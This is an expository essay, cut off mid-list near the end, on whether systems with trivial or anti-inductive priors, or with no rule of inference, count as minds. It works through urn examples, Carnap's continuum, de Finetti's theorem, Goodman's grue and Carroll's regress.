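# Does a system that cannot learn or infer have a mind? Trivial priors, anti-inductive priors and the definition of "mind"

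## The question and the ideas it rests on

People usually assume that a mind learns from what happens to it and draws conclusions from what it already accepts, but some systems fail to do one or the other. A program can record a coin landing heads all day and never change the odds it gives for the next flip. A database can hold every premise of an argument without ever containing the conclusion. Whether such systems have minds depends partly on how they work and partly on what "mind" means. Probability theory, logic and the philosophy of mind each supply part of an answer, though few writers in those fields have addressed this exact question.

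### The 2013 exchange

The question took its present form on LessWrong, a website whose members discuss reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site, asked what people find so terrifying in the idea that some possible minds might never agree with them, even in principle. A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept, and many readers took the denial that such arguments exist as a point about morality. On 5 November 2013, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Chris Hallquist reported that one reader was astonished to learn that the denial also covered mathematics and science. He set out to supply the examples that the original post had lacked.

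Hallquist wrote that some possible minds do not recognise modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Others reason counter-inductively, so the more often something has happened, the less likely they think it is to happen again. Still others "never learn anything", because the probabilities they start with make every observation irrelevant to the next. Hallquist conceded that such minds would probably not evolve, and would not last long if somebody programmed one as an AI. The argument required only that they be possible. If physics and arithmetic are objective even though none of their arguments would persuade every possible mind, then the lack of a universally compelling moral argument is no evidence against objective moral truth.

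One reader agreed with the message but was unsure whether the systems in the examples "deserve to be called 'minds'". This was very probably Nick Tarleton, since another participant in the thread credits Tarleton with the option of defining them as non-minds. The reader did not require a mind to do anything interesting with sentences, and would have accepted something like modus ponens "on some level". A dog that runs to the door when it sees the lead might meet that condition. The doubt was about systems that make no such inference at all.

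A reply, which the user Vaniver later defended, proposed to "taboo 'mind'", meaning to continue the discussion without the word. It pointed out that logical arguments obviously do not alter all physical processes, and that any mind is itself a physical process. Anyone who grants both points may find it hard to see what Tarleton's doubt is about, apart from how to use a word. But the same reply also offered a view of what the word should cover. It suggested treating minds as one sort of optimisation process, meaning a process that narrows the range of future outcomes. Somebody objected that natural selection optimises but has no mind, and Vaniver answered that optimisation was meant as one precondition among others.

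### Three test systems and a rock

Hallquist's examples are sketches, and the question is easier to handle with three simplified systems in their place.

The *trivial-prior system* watches a series of events and gives a probability for the next one. It gives the same probability whatever it has seen, so after thirty heads in a row, its probability for another head is unchanged.

The *anti-inductive system* also observes events and assigns probabilities. Each time an event occurs, the system lowers the probability it assigns to the next occurrence, so after a long run of sunrises it would give another sunrise a very low probability.

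The *non-inferring system* stores premises, perhaps a great many, but has no process for drawing conclusions from them. It can hold "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" forever without concluding "the street is wet".

The limiting case is a rock, which stores no premises and gives no probabilities. The example comes from *Created Already In Motion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which claims that no argument, however good, can set a static thing in motion. Yudkowsky calls what the rock lacks a "dynamic", meaning something that happens inside a system over time, as opposed to data that the system holds. A dynamic cannot be put on paper, because paper is static too. It is therefore hard to say how the non-inferring system differs from a rock with two premises chalked on it, which also holds premises and concludes nothing. Any difference must lie in something else the system does with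 its sentences, such as retrieving them on request or acting on them one at a time.

The three systems have different defects. The anti-inductive system responds to every observation, and only the direction of its response is odd. The trivial-prior system may do a good deal of inference. In an example that Hallquist took from Yudkowsky, a monkey fills an urn with ten balls, each with a one-in-four chance of being red, and somebody then draws three reds. The reasoner correctly works out how likely three reds would be for every possible mixture of balls, reweights the mixtures accordingly, averages over the remaining balls, and gets one in four again. The non-inferring system can keep taking in new premises, and in that thin sense it acquires information. Failing to learn and failing to infer are therefore separate failures, and a reason for denying that one of these systems has a mind may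 not apply to another.

Two phrases can cause confusion. Hallquist and Yudkowsky call the prior that never learns a "maximum-entropy" prior. Strictly, that label fits a fair coin, where every sequence of heads and tails is equally probable, but not the monkey's urn, where red and white have unequal chances. The term "trivial prior" covers both. The phrase "does not recognise modus ponens" could describe a system that rejects the rule when somebody states it, applies it only on some topics, or never makes the inference. The non-inferring system is the last and most extreme of these.

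In that extreme form, it is hard to reconcile with *Created Already In Motion*, the post that Hallquist was drawing on. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of the post, which MinibearRex (2012) reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Created Already In Motion*, a mind needs some dynamic rules "of inference or action" to be a mind. Read literally, this puts Tarleton's doubt close to Yudkowsky's own position, though a system with no rules of inference would still qualify if it had rules of action.

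### Prior, posterior and updating

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody takes one without looking and flips it twice. Before the first flip, the probability of two heads is 5/8, and heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each have probability 1/8. These four probabilities form a *prior*, which is the set of probabilities a system gives to whole sequences of observations before it observes anything.

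Now the first flip comes up heads. This rules out the two sequences that begin with tails, leaving heads-heads with 5/8 and heads-tails with 1/8. Dividing each by their total, 6/8, gives 5/6 and 1/6. These new probabilities are the *posterior*, and replacing the old probabilities with them is *updating*. The chance of heads on the second flip rises from 3/4 to 5/6, because the first head is some evidence for the two-headed coin.

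"The prior" is sometimes used loosely to mean a single starting figure, here the 3/4. The whole list also determines how each observation will change the later predictions. A different list could start from the same 3/4 and stay there whatever the first flip showed. So two systems can begin with identical predictions and update by identical arithmetic, yet only one of them will learn from the coin.

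### Induction and modus ponens

*Induction* is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has found the bakery open on forty Mondays reasonably expects it to be open on the next, though it may be closed for a holiday. Yudkowsky, in *Inductive prior*, calls a prior "inductive" if it helps a system learn once evidence arrives. His example is a coin that lands heads only a quarter of the time. A system that follows Laplace's rule (after r heads in n flips, the chance of heads next is (r+1)/(n+2)) will come to predict tails with a probability of about three quarters. An anti-inductive system resembles a roulette player who thinks, after a run of red, that black is due.

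*Modus ponens* is a form of deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If it is raining, and if rain means a wet street, then the street is wet. The name refers both to a rule that one can write down and to a step that a system takes. Yudkowsky describes the step as adding Y to the pool of beliefs whenever X and "if X then Y" are already in it. Yudkowsky and Hallquist both conclude from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll that adding the rule to the pool as another belief does not make the system take the step.

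Philosophers have long asked what justifies induction. Hallquist also used Carroll's dialogue to argue that it makes just as much sense to ask what justifies deduction. This is why a post about universally compelling arguments could discuss a failure of logic alongside two peculiar sets of probabilities. In all three cases, the system lacks something that an argument would have to rely on but cannot supply.

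### Belief and desire

A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Neither the belief nor the desire explains her action on its own. If she wanted to get wet, the same belief would lead her to leave the umbrella at home. Here, *belief* and *desire* mean states that explain behaviour together in this way.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey built a theory of probability on the idea. In passages that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Where do Bayesian priors come from*, Ramsey allowed that people might be able to measure a belief by looking inward, but argued that probability requires measuring belief as a basis of action. To do this, he assumed that people act in whatever way they think most likely to bring about what they want. He admitted that psychologists had by then universally discarded this psychological theory, but still thought it fairly close to the truth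 in the cases that most concerned him.

The trivial-prior system does rather well by this standard. If it is offered a prize for each correct guess about the monkey's urn, and chooses whichever colour it gives the higher probability, it will guess white every time. An observer can explain its guesses by saying that it believes white is more likely and wants the prize, without mentioning learning. The non-inferring system is harder to place, because a belief explains an action only where something connects the two. Yudkowsky imagines a system that accepts that there is a toddler on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is the thing to do, but doesn't move because it has no process that turns such judgements into movement.

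A participant in the 2013 thread described a mind that breaks down in a different way. It wants to live, believes a certain drink will kill it, and concludes that it should therefore have the drink. The participant argued that nobody need consider this mind for long because it would soon die. But even before it drinks, anyone watching it reach for the glass would naturally suppose that it wanted to die or didn't know what was in the glass. They would need some further reason to think that it wanted to live and believed the drink would kill it.

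### Three questions in one

"Does it have a mind?" runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

One question is what the system does: whether its probability for the next event changes after an observation, and in which direction, or whether its store ever gains a sentence that nobody put there. Anyone with access to the mechanism can check this, and two people who disagree about everything else should get the same answers. The wording still needs some care. Hallquist's post describes minds that "reason" counter-inductively, and Yudkowsky describes beings that "believe" simpler theories are less likely to be correct. Using either verb assumes that the system has a mental life, which is the point at issue. The phrase "gives a lower probability" avoids that assumption.

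Another question is what "mind" means, which people can't answer by inspecting the mechanism. A comment in the thread about the word "morality" applies here too. In its example, all humans had only ever spoken one language, called "the Language", until aliens arrived who communicated in structured sounds of their own. People would argue over whether the aliens had the Language, and their disagreement would be about whether the name referred to one particular thing or to a kind of thing. Every mind people have dealt with so far has learned and inferred to some degree, but learning and inferring could be part of what "mind" means or only features these examples share.

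In 2013, Hallquist's defence of moral objectivity depended on the answer, because it rested on a comparison between morality and mathematics. If Tarleton was right and none of the three systems is a mind, Hallquist's examples no longer show that some mind would resist a proof in arithmetic. A critic could then say that every mind accepts modus ponens, so mathematics has universally compelling arguments after all, while morality may still have none. The comparison would fail because of how "mind" was defined, with no change in what any of the systems does. One participant called excluding the systems by definition a dodge.

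However, the decision has a limited reach. Hallquist also described a person who gets along well enough in daily life but would keep believing that the earth is young whatever the evidence. Whether such a person exists is an empirical question, as Hallquist said, but hardly anyone would deny that they had a mind. In a note added after the first comments, Hallquist wondered whether some readers were really troubled by the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On that thesis, an agent that learned and inferred perfectly could follow every step of a moral argument and go on making paperclips. Refusing to call the three test systems minds does not rule out such an agent.

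## Priors that never learn and priors that expect reversals

Suppose an urn contains red and white balls, and the first three draws are all red. Five systems that all update correctly and differ only in their priors can assign probabilities of 4/5, 1/2, 2/7, 1/4 and 1/5 to red on the fourth draw.

### Three reds in a row

Laplace's rule gives (3+1)/(3+2), which is 4/5. The rule follows if every draw has the same chance of being red and every value of that chance, from zero to one, is equally likely beforehand. Drawing three reds makes the high values more probable, which raises the probability that the next draw is red.

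A system that treats the draws as fair and independent gives 1/2.

After three red draws from the monkey's urn of ten balls, the probability that the next ball is red is still 1/4. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this prior the "binomial monkey prior" in *Probability Theory*, and Yudkowsky borrowed it for *Inductive Bias* (2007). Let C(10,k) be the number of ways to choose k balls out of ten. Before any draw, the probability that the urn holds k reds is C(10,k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(10−k). If it does hold k reds, the chance that the first three draws are all red is k(k−1)(k−2)/720. Multiplying the two turns C(10,k) into C(7,k−3) and leaves the powers unchanged. After division by the total, the probability that j reds remain among the last seven balls is C(7,j) × (1/4)^j × (3/4)^(7−j). These are the probabilities we would get if the monkey had tossed seven balls into an empty urn.

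The system does revise its estimate of the urn. The expected number of reds among the original ten rises from 2.5 to 4.75, but the whole increase comes from the three balls already drawn. The expected number among the other seven stays at 1.75. One reader of *Inductive Bias* objected to its claim that all learning is induction, since a person who sees a white swan has at least learned that one swan is white. The trivial-prior system learns in that sense too, but it never learns anything about the cases it hasn't seen.

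If we know that an urn started with five red and five white balls, then after we draw three reds without replacement, two of the remaining seven balls are red. The chance that the next ball is red is therefore 2/7. Each red drawn lowers the chance of another, which is a reasonable conclusion. Card players reason the same way when they count aces.

The last urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. After each draw, somebody puts the ball back and adds a ball of the opposite colour. After three reds, one of the five balls is red, so the chance of drawing red again is 1/5. In general, after r reds and w whites in n draws, the chance of red is (w+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule with the colours exchanged. This *opposite-colour urn* is an exact version of the anti-inductive system. The mathematician Bernard Friedman described a family of such urns in 1949.

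### Two meanings of "maximum entropy"

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities, and it is highest when all of them are equally probable. The phrase "maximum-entropy prior" therefore means little until somebody specifies the possibilities.

Ten draws, each either red or not, can come out in 1,024 orders. Of these, 128 begin with three reds, and half of those continue with a fourth. If every order is equally likely, the chance of a fourth red after three reds is therefore 1/2, and the chance of red is also 1/2 after any other beginning. Jaynes called a system with this prior the "poorly informed robot", according to a comment on the LessWrong post *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*.

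Spreading probability evenly over sequences of draws prevents learning, but spreading it evenly over the possible compositions of an urn allows fast learning. An urn of ten balls has only eleven possible compositions, from no reds to ten. If each has probability 1/11, the chance of red after three reds is 4/5, as Laplace's rule requires. *Elementary parameter estimation*, a set of notes on Jaynes's book, traces the link to Thomas Bayes's 1763 paper: if all values of an unknown chance are equally likely, every composition of the urn is equally likely too.

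The two senses of "maximum entropy" confused some readers of Yudkowsky's post, although people who use the term differently agree about the arithmetic. In the discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias*, one reader objected that the prior they would call "maximum entropy" certainly does change with evidence. Another suggested that Yudkowsky meant maximum entropy over the draws rather than over the parameters of a model. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Justifying Induction*, used the term in the other sense, for complete ignorance of an urn's contents, and concluded that each white ball drawn then makes the next more likely to be white.

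They could still disagree about which kind of uniform prior better expresses ignorance. David Wolpert, in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), criticised the philosopher Gerhard Schurz for recommending a prior that is uniform over frequencies. According to Wolpert, thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. For a box of gas with a hundred molecules, this prior gives the same probability, 1/101, to all of them being in the left half and to an even split. Treating the molecules as independent gives a probability of about one in 10^30 that all are in the left half, which fits the observation that gas does not gather in one half of its container. A prior that never learns can be the right one when the draws are independent and their probabilities are already known.

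Richard Pettigrew considered the harder case, where nobody knows the chances, in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively* (2022). He concluded that rationality must permit the uniform prior that blocks learning, however much people dislike the consequences. He had previously argued that rationality requires this prior.

### Carnap's continuum

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put learners and non-learners on one scale in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). With two colours, the chance of red after r reds in n draws is

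(r + λ/2) / (n + λ).

The number λ (lambda) measures how much evidence it takes to change the system's estimate. It works like λ imaginary draws, half of them red, added to the real ones. With λ = 0, the estimate equals the observed frequency, so three reds make a fourth certain. With λ = 2, the formula becomes Laplace's rule and gives 4/5. With λ = 100, it gives 53/103, or about 51 per cent. The larger λ is, the more slowly the system learns. As λ grows without limit, the estimate approaches 1/2 whatever the system has drawn, so the fair-coin version of the trivial prior, which never learns, lies at the far end of Carnap's scale. Replacing λ/2 with λ/4 gives a similar scale with the monkey's urn at its far end.

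Carnap's scale runs from zero to infinity, but the formula also makes sense for some negative numbers. With λ = −10 it gives (3−5)/(3−10), or 2/7, which is the answer for the urn with five balls of each colour. An evenly divided urn of N balls corresponds to λ = −N, and the formula fails after N draws, when the denominator reaches zero and the urn is empty. After three reds, a very large urn with λ = −1,000 gives a 49.85 per cent chance of another red, while a prior that learns very slowly, with λ = +1,000, gives 50.15 per cent. The trivial prior, which stays at 50 per cent, is the boundary between learning and anti-learning.

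### The limit on anti-induction

The evenly divided urn is anti-inductive only until it runs out of balls. A general form of this limit applies to every prior that ignores the order of events.

A prior is *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence depends on how many reds it contains and not on where they fall. Under Laplace's rule, for example, red-red-white and white-red-red are equally probable. Now score each red as 1 and each white as 0. In an exchangeable sequence of n draws, all the scores have the same variance v, and every pair of scores has the same correlation c. The variance of the total number of reds is then

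nv + n(n−1)cv.

No variance can be negative. Dividing by nv gives 1 + (n−1)c ≥ 0, and so

c ≥ −1/(n−1).

With ten draws, the correlation cannot fall below −1/9. The urn with five of each colour reaches this limit because its total is always five and so has no variance. With 101 draws, the limit is −1/100. If the sequence never ends, the condition must hold for every n, which rules out any negative correlation.

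An endless exchangeable prior cannot be anti-inductive, because of a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that such a prior always matches the beliefs of somebody who thinks each draw has the same fixed chance t of being red but may not know what t is. The probability that the next draw is red is the average of t, weighted by how probable each value is. After one red, it becomes the average of t² divided by the average of t. This is never lower than before, because the average of a square is never lower than the square of the average, and the two are equal only when t has a single possible value. So either the first red makes another more likely or no observation ever changes the probability of red.

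Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, asks whether all counter-inductive priors fail to be exchangeable. They do for infinite sequences, but not all do for finite ones. Suppose a prior says that exactly one of 101 ravens is white and that it is equally likely to be at any position in the sequence. This prior is exchangeable, yet after a hundred black ravens it makes the next one certain to be white. Schwarz also asks whether all priors that are not exchangeable are counter-inductive. A prior on which tomorrow's weather is likely to resemble today's is a counterexample. It isn't exchangeable, because the order of wet and dry days affects how probable a sequence is, but a wet day still makes rain tomorrow more likely.

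Schwarz suggests that exchangeability may explain why people expect the future to resemble the past. A thousand ravens, each black or white, can appear in 2^1000 different sequences, and no creature could store a probability for each one. An exchangeable prior needs only a few numbers. But the opposite-colour urn also needs only a few, a count of reds and a count of whites. Limited memory therefore favours simple rules, including some that expect the future to differ from the past. In a later post, Schwarz also doubts that a rational person's prior should be exchangeable.

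### An urn that expects reversals for ever

A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* guessed that a proper probability distribution that is "anti-inductive in the long run" makes no sense. The opposite-colour urn is a counterexample. *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky's sequel to *Inductive Bias*, explains that a rule for predicting the next draw becomes a complete prior when its successive predictions are multiplied together. A reader later posted a short program that does this for Laplace's rule and for one minus Laplace's rule, which is the opposite-colour urn. The chances of red and white add up to one after every possible history, so the probabilities of all sequences of a given length also add up to one. The urn gains a ball with each draw, so it never runs out.

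This prior avoids the limit described in the last few paragraphs because the probability it assigns to a sequence depends on the order of the colors. For example, red-red-white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, while red-white-red has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The commenter's guess had some basis, though. A system with this prior is certain that reds will make up half of the draws in the long run. Any prior implies, with certainty, that its predictions will match the actual frequency on average over a long enough sequence. Under the opposite-colour rule, the two can match only at one half. If the frequency of red settled at 70 per cent, for example, the rule's predictions would settle at 30 per cent and the mismatch would never end.

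The share of reds also approaches one half faster than it would with a fair coin. After n draws, the next draw shrinks the lead (the number of reds minus the number of whites) by a fraction 1/(n+2) on average. The average squared lead after n draws is therefore (n+2)/3, compared with n for a fair coin. After 10,000 draws a typical lead is about 58, compared with 100 for the coin. In both cases the lead, as a share of all draws, tends to zero. By the system's own prior, its predictions should therefore end up very close to 1/2, where they are hard to distinguish from those of a system that never learns.

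Under another prior, the expectation of a reversal never weakens. Each draw has a 9/10 chance of differing from the one before, so the chance of red after a red is 1/10 at both the second draw and the millionth. This prior also makes a long-run frequency of one half certain. Unlike with the opposite-colour urn, its predictions depend only on the latest draw, not on how often red has come up before.

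### Ten reds in a row

Each prior's probabilities sum to one, so a prior that gives some sequences more probability must give others less. The table shows each prior's prediction after three reds and the probability it assigned, before any draws, to two particular sequences of ten draws.

| Prior | Red after three reds | Ten reds in a row | Ten alternating draws, red first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 4/5 | 1/11 | 1/2,772 |
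| Fair independent draws | 1/2 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Binomial monkey | 1/4 | 1/1,048,576 | about 1/4,315 |
| Five red, five white | 2/7 | 0 | 1/252 |
| Opposite-colour urn | 1/5 | 1/39,916,800 | 1/462 |

On the alternating sequence, both anti-inductive priors do better than the coin and much better than Laplace's rule, because they favour sequences in which the colours are balanced. They do very badly on a run of reds. For ten reds in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, while the opposite-colour urn gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × … × 1/11, or about 1 in 40 million.

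Suppose that a system is almost certain of the opposite-colour urn but reserves one millionth of its prior for Laplace's rule. After ten reds, the odds in favour of Laplace's rule are one millionth of 39,916,800/11, or about 3.6 to 1. The system's probability that the next ball will be red jumps from 13 per cent after eight reds to 74 per cent after ten and 90 per cent after eleven. A far smaller share would delay this reversal surprisingly little. With a share of one part in 10^100, seventy reds would be enough to make Laplace's rule more likely than not.

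The same holds for a system that never learns. If it gives Laplace's rule a one-in-a-million probability and fair independent draws the rest, Laplace's rule becomes the more probable of the two after twenty-five reds in a row. One of the confused readers in the *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias* discussion noticed that the problem seems to arise only when somebody builds an unjustified assumption into the prior and then refuses to consider that it might be wrong.

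To remain anti-inductive through any run of reds, a system has to give a probability of exactly zero to Laplace's rule and to every other hypothesis that makes long runs of red reasonably likely. Philosophers call such a prior dogmatic. The trivial-prior system and the anti-inductive system are both dogmatic, unlike people who are merely cautious or contrary, whose opinions usually converge given enough evidence.

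### Why complexity cannot keep winning

Yudkowsky's strange minds also consider simpler theories less likely to be correct. This makes their priors "anti-Occamian", after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher whose razor favours simplicity. No prior over infinitely many hypotheses can consistently rate simpler ones as less likely.

If each level of complexity contains only finitely many hypotheses, they can all be listed from the simplest upwards. If each hypothesis were more probable than the one before it, the second would have some probability above zero, perhaps one in a million. Every later hypothesis would have more than that, so a million of them together would have a probability greater than one, which is impossible. However a system arranges its prior, the probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero as the hypotheses grow more complicated.

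This is much weaker than the razor scientists use. A prior may favour the more complicated theory in every comparison among the first billion, as long as the probabilities fall after that. With a finite list of theories, it may reverse the usual order completely. *Justifying Induction* concedes that nobody can prove the stronger form necessarily true, though an earlier post by the same writer derived a weak form of the razor from probability theory.

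A learner can also be indifferent to simplicity, a case the economists Gilboa and Samuelson examine in *Preferring Simplicity* (2009). Lisa and Sally check whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods and observe 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally picks the simplest theory that fits, that the bus runs every other period. Lisa considers all fitting theories equally good and happens to choose the binary digits of 43/128. Her theory also matches the record perfectly, but it predicts that the bus will run in the next period and then never again.

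Gilboa and Samuelson prove that, for an infinitely patient reasoner, a preference for simplicity does at least as well as indifference and sometimes better, unless the environment is designed to mislead people who prefer simple theories. Sally, who prefers simplicity, can work through the theories in order from the simplest, discarding each one that fails, until she reaches the true one. Lisa, who is indifferent, always has countless theories left that predict a bus and countless others that predict none. They add that someone who can conceive of every unrefuted theory but cannot choose among them will behave exactly like someone who can conceive of none. An anti-Occamian, who prefers complicated theories, could not use Sally's method in reverse, because there is no most complicated theory to start from.

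### Rules that support themselves

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines asking minds with anti-inductive priors why they keep using them when they never seem to work. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black defended the use of induction to support induction, most fully in *Self-Supporting Inductive Arguments* (1958). His argument concerns the rule that if most examined As have been B, the next A will probably be B. In most of its past uses, this rule has led from true premises to a true conclusion, so by the rule itself, it will probably do so next time. Black denied that the argument is circular in the usual way, because its premises don't include the claim that the rule is reliable. The argument only uses the rule to get from the premises to the conclusion.

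Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1957, as Schurz reports, that counter-induction can justify itself in the same way. It has failed in the past, so by its own standard it will succeed in the future. If the form of the argument were enough to justify a rule, it would justify two rules that contradict each other. Schurz concludes that such arguments have no value as justifications.

Induction supports its own continued use while it succeeds, whereas counter-induction does so only while it fails. A long string of failures would count against induction by its own standard, and if counter-induction began to succeed, a counter-inductive reasoner would expect the success to end. This difference doesn't help anyone choose between the rules without already relying on one of them, since only an inductive reasoner regards a record of failure as a bad sign.

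Yudkowsky accepts this circularity, arguing that people have to judge their reasoning with the minds they already have and that nobody can give a justification that would satisfy a mind with no starting assumptions. He still rejects circular arguments such as believing that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams because it is written on a sheet of paper, and believing the paper because it is also written there that everything on it is true. There is no plausible account of how the paper could have come to carry the right figure. Natural selection provides such an account for brains that learn from experience, since it would have removed those with anti-inductive priors. This explains why people trust induction and why they are probably right to, but it gives a counter-inductive reasoner no reason to change, because the evidence about evolution is itself a record of the past.

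Neither system argues for its prior. When a reader of *Inductive Bias* spoke of people updating their priors, Yudkowsky answered that priors don't update, because they do the updating. A system with the opposite-colour urn prior has no separate part that judges its past predictions. A system could judge its record only if its prior had included some alternative from the start, such as the one given a one-in-a-million share.

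### Grue

So far "inductive" has meant expecting more red after red. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that what counts as "more of the same" depends on the words people use to sort their observations. An object is *grue* if somebody first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Expecting the next ones to be green and expecting them to be grue both project the past into the future, but the two expectations conflict for emeralds first examined after the date, which would have to be blue to be grue.

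In Schwarz's version, a raven is "blight" if it is among the first hundred and black, or comes later and is white. It is "whack" if it is among the first hundred and white, or comes later and is black. A system that applies Laplace's rule to these two categories sees a hundred black ravens. All of them are blight, so it gives the next raven a 101/102 chance, or about 99 per cent, of being blight, which now means being white. The system therefore looks confidently anti-inductive to an observer who sorts ravens by colour, but like an ordinary learner to one who sorts them into blight and whack.

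A natural objection is that "blight" is defined by position in the sequence and "black" is not. Goodman answered that the relation is symmetrical, because somebody who had grown up with "blight" and "whack" would have to define a black raven as one that is blight and among the first hundred, or whack and later. His own solution was that people should project the predicates they have successfully projected before, such as "green". Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the problem or only describes a habit.

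According to Schwarz, the philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks it is enough for a person's prior to be exchangeable over some set of categories, because the person will then expect past frequencies in those categories to continue. Schwarz calls this capitulation, since it leaves no objective standard by which the blight-user is unreasonable. Both accept the mathematics but disagree about whether rationality requires more than coherence.

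The trivial prior is less sensitive to vocabulary than the anti-inductive prior. If each draw is an independent fair coin toss, every sequence of colours is equally probable, and remains so however we swap the names of the colours from one draw to the next. The fair-coin system therefore fails to learn whichever names we choose. The categories we use do affect whether the anti-inductive system counts as expecting the opposite of what has happened.

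### The gambler's fallacy

People learn from experience in most of what they do, but many also commit the *gambler's fallacy*, which resembles the opposite-colour urn. They believe that after a run of one outcome, an independent process is more likely to produce a different one. This would be correct for draws from a small urn without replacement. Matthew Rabin's *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2002) models these people as though they thought of a coin as a small urn that somebody refills from time to time. In the model, they also read too much into short runs when they don't know the underlying rate. For example, a person can expect tails after several heads from a coin they know is fair, but conclude too quickly that a new fund manager is brilliant after a few good results.

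Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue, in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), looked for the habit in judges in American asylum cases, loan officers in a field experiment in India, and umpires in Major League Baseball. If the merits of successive cases are unrelated, a decision on one case should not help to predict the next, but in all three groups it did. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Baseball provides the clearest evidence because cameras record where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

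The effect, a gap of 3.3 points, is small compared with that of the urns. In the opposite-colour urn, the chance of red on the second draw is 33 points lower after a red than after a white. Drawing without replacement from an urn of about 31 balls would produce a gap of 3.3 points. The effect still matters over thousands of cases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue estimate that about 2 per cent of asylum decisions would have gone the other way if not for the previous decision.

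Chen, Moskowitz and Shue observed decisions and inferred the beliefs behind them. Other explanations are possible, since a judge might be trying to keep to a quota, or an average case might seem weak after a strong one. They found that quotas fit the evidence poorly, but they could not completely rule out the effect of contrast with the preceding case. The pattern was stronger after longer runs of similar decisions, as the gambler's fallacy would predict. It was weaker among experienced decision makers and among loan officers whose pay depended more heavily on being right.

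## Following a rule of inference and believing it

Giving the non-inferring system the missing rule as one more sentence would not enable it to conclude from the rain that the street is wet. Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in 1895 about why this doesn't work.

### Carroll's regress

In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

(A) Things that equal the same thing equal each other.

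(B) The two sides of this triangle equal the same thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z. He points out that a reader might also doubt the link between them, so Achilles asks him to accept the link as well:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees. He then asks what would happen if he accepted A, B and C but still not Z. Achilles has to add another sentence:

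(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

After D comes a conditional about A, B, C and D. The Tortoise's list of accepted sentences can grow for ever without including Z.

The Tortoise accepts everything Achilles puts to him except Z. Achilles goes wrong by treating a missing step as a missing premise. In the terms of *Created Already In Motion*, the Tortoise has the data but lacks the dynamic. The post applies the same point to systems that could improve themselves. A system might store a proof that it would work better with some new process, but the proof changes nothing unless the system already has a working process for replacing its code with code it judges better.

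However, a machine that already runs text can gain a new process from stored text, as a computer does when it loads a program. Devitt and Roberts (2023) note in *Changing Our Logic* that a program's rules govern a computer only because other rules, built into the hardware and not written down anywhere in the machine, put them into effect. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds for a system with no working process. A system that already has some processes may be able to get others from sentences, and philosophers disagree about how much it needs to start with.

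### The raven in the box

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this issue in 1974 while attacking W. V. O. Quine's view that people can revise the laws of logic in much the same way as scientific hypotheses. Romina Birman, who then published under the name Padró, later called it the *adoption problem*. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman divides adoption into two phases: a person accepts a logical principle and then, because of that, starts to infer by it. The problem is that anyone who already infers by a basic principle has no need to adopt it, and anyone who doesn't infer by it seems unable to adopt it.

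In *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) retell Kripke's main example. A reasonable and cooperative person believes that all ravens are black but cannot infer anything about a particular case from a general statement. You show this person a closed box, say there is a raven inside, and ask whether the raven is black. The person doesn't know. You explain that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The person believes you but still can't tell you the raven's colour. You add that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and "this raven is black" is one of its instances, but the person still can't see what follows about this raven.

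To use the new principle, the person would have to reason that *all* universal statements imply their instances, so *this* one does. But that is a step from a general statement to a particular case, which is the kind of step the person cannot take.

The same thing happens with modus ponens, as Fiore (2022) shows in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*. Harry accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark". He can apply general statements to particular cases, but he has never used modus ponens. Somebody tells him that, for any x and y, if he accepts x and "if x then y", he should accept y. He applies this to his own case and gets the conditional that if he accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark", he should accept "it is dark". He also knows that he accepts both sentences, but he needs modus ponens to conclude from this and the conditional that he should accept "it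 is dark".

Kripke and Birman claim that no argument using only rules Harry already has leads from what he accepts to the conclusion. They are not predicting how a real person would behave. Hearing the rule might cause somebody to start using it, as a blow to the head might.

### Four theses that conflict

Fairbank and Hlobil restate the problem as four theses that cannot all be true:

- *Rationality*: people rationally adopt a principle only if they could not infer by it before and they start to do so because they accept it.
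- *Inference Dependence*: accepting a principle has this effect only through two inferences, one that uses the principle as a premise and another that applies it to the case in hand.
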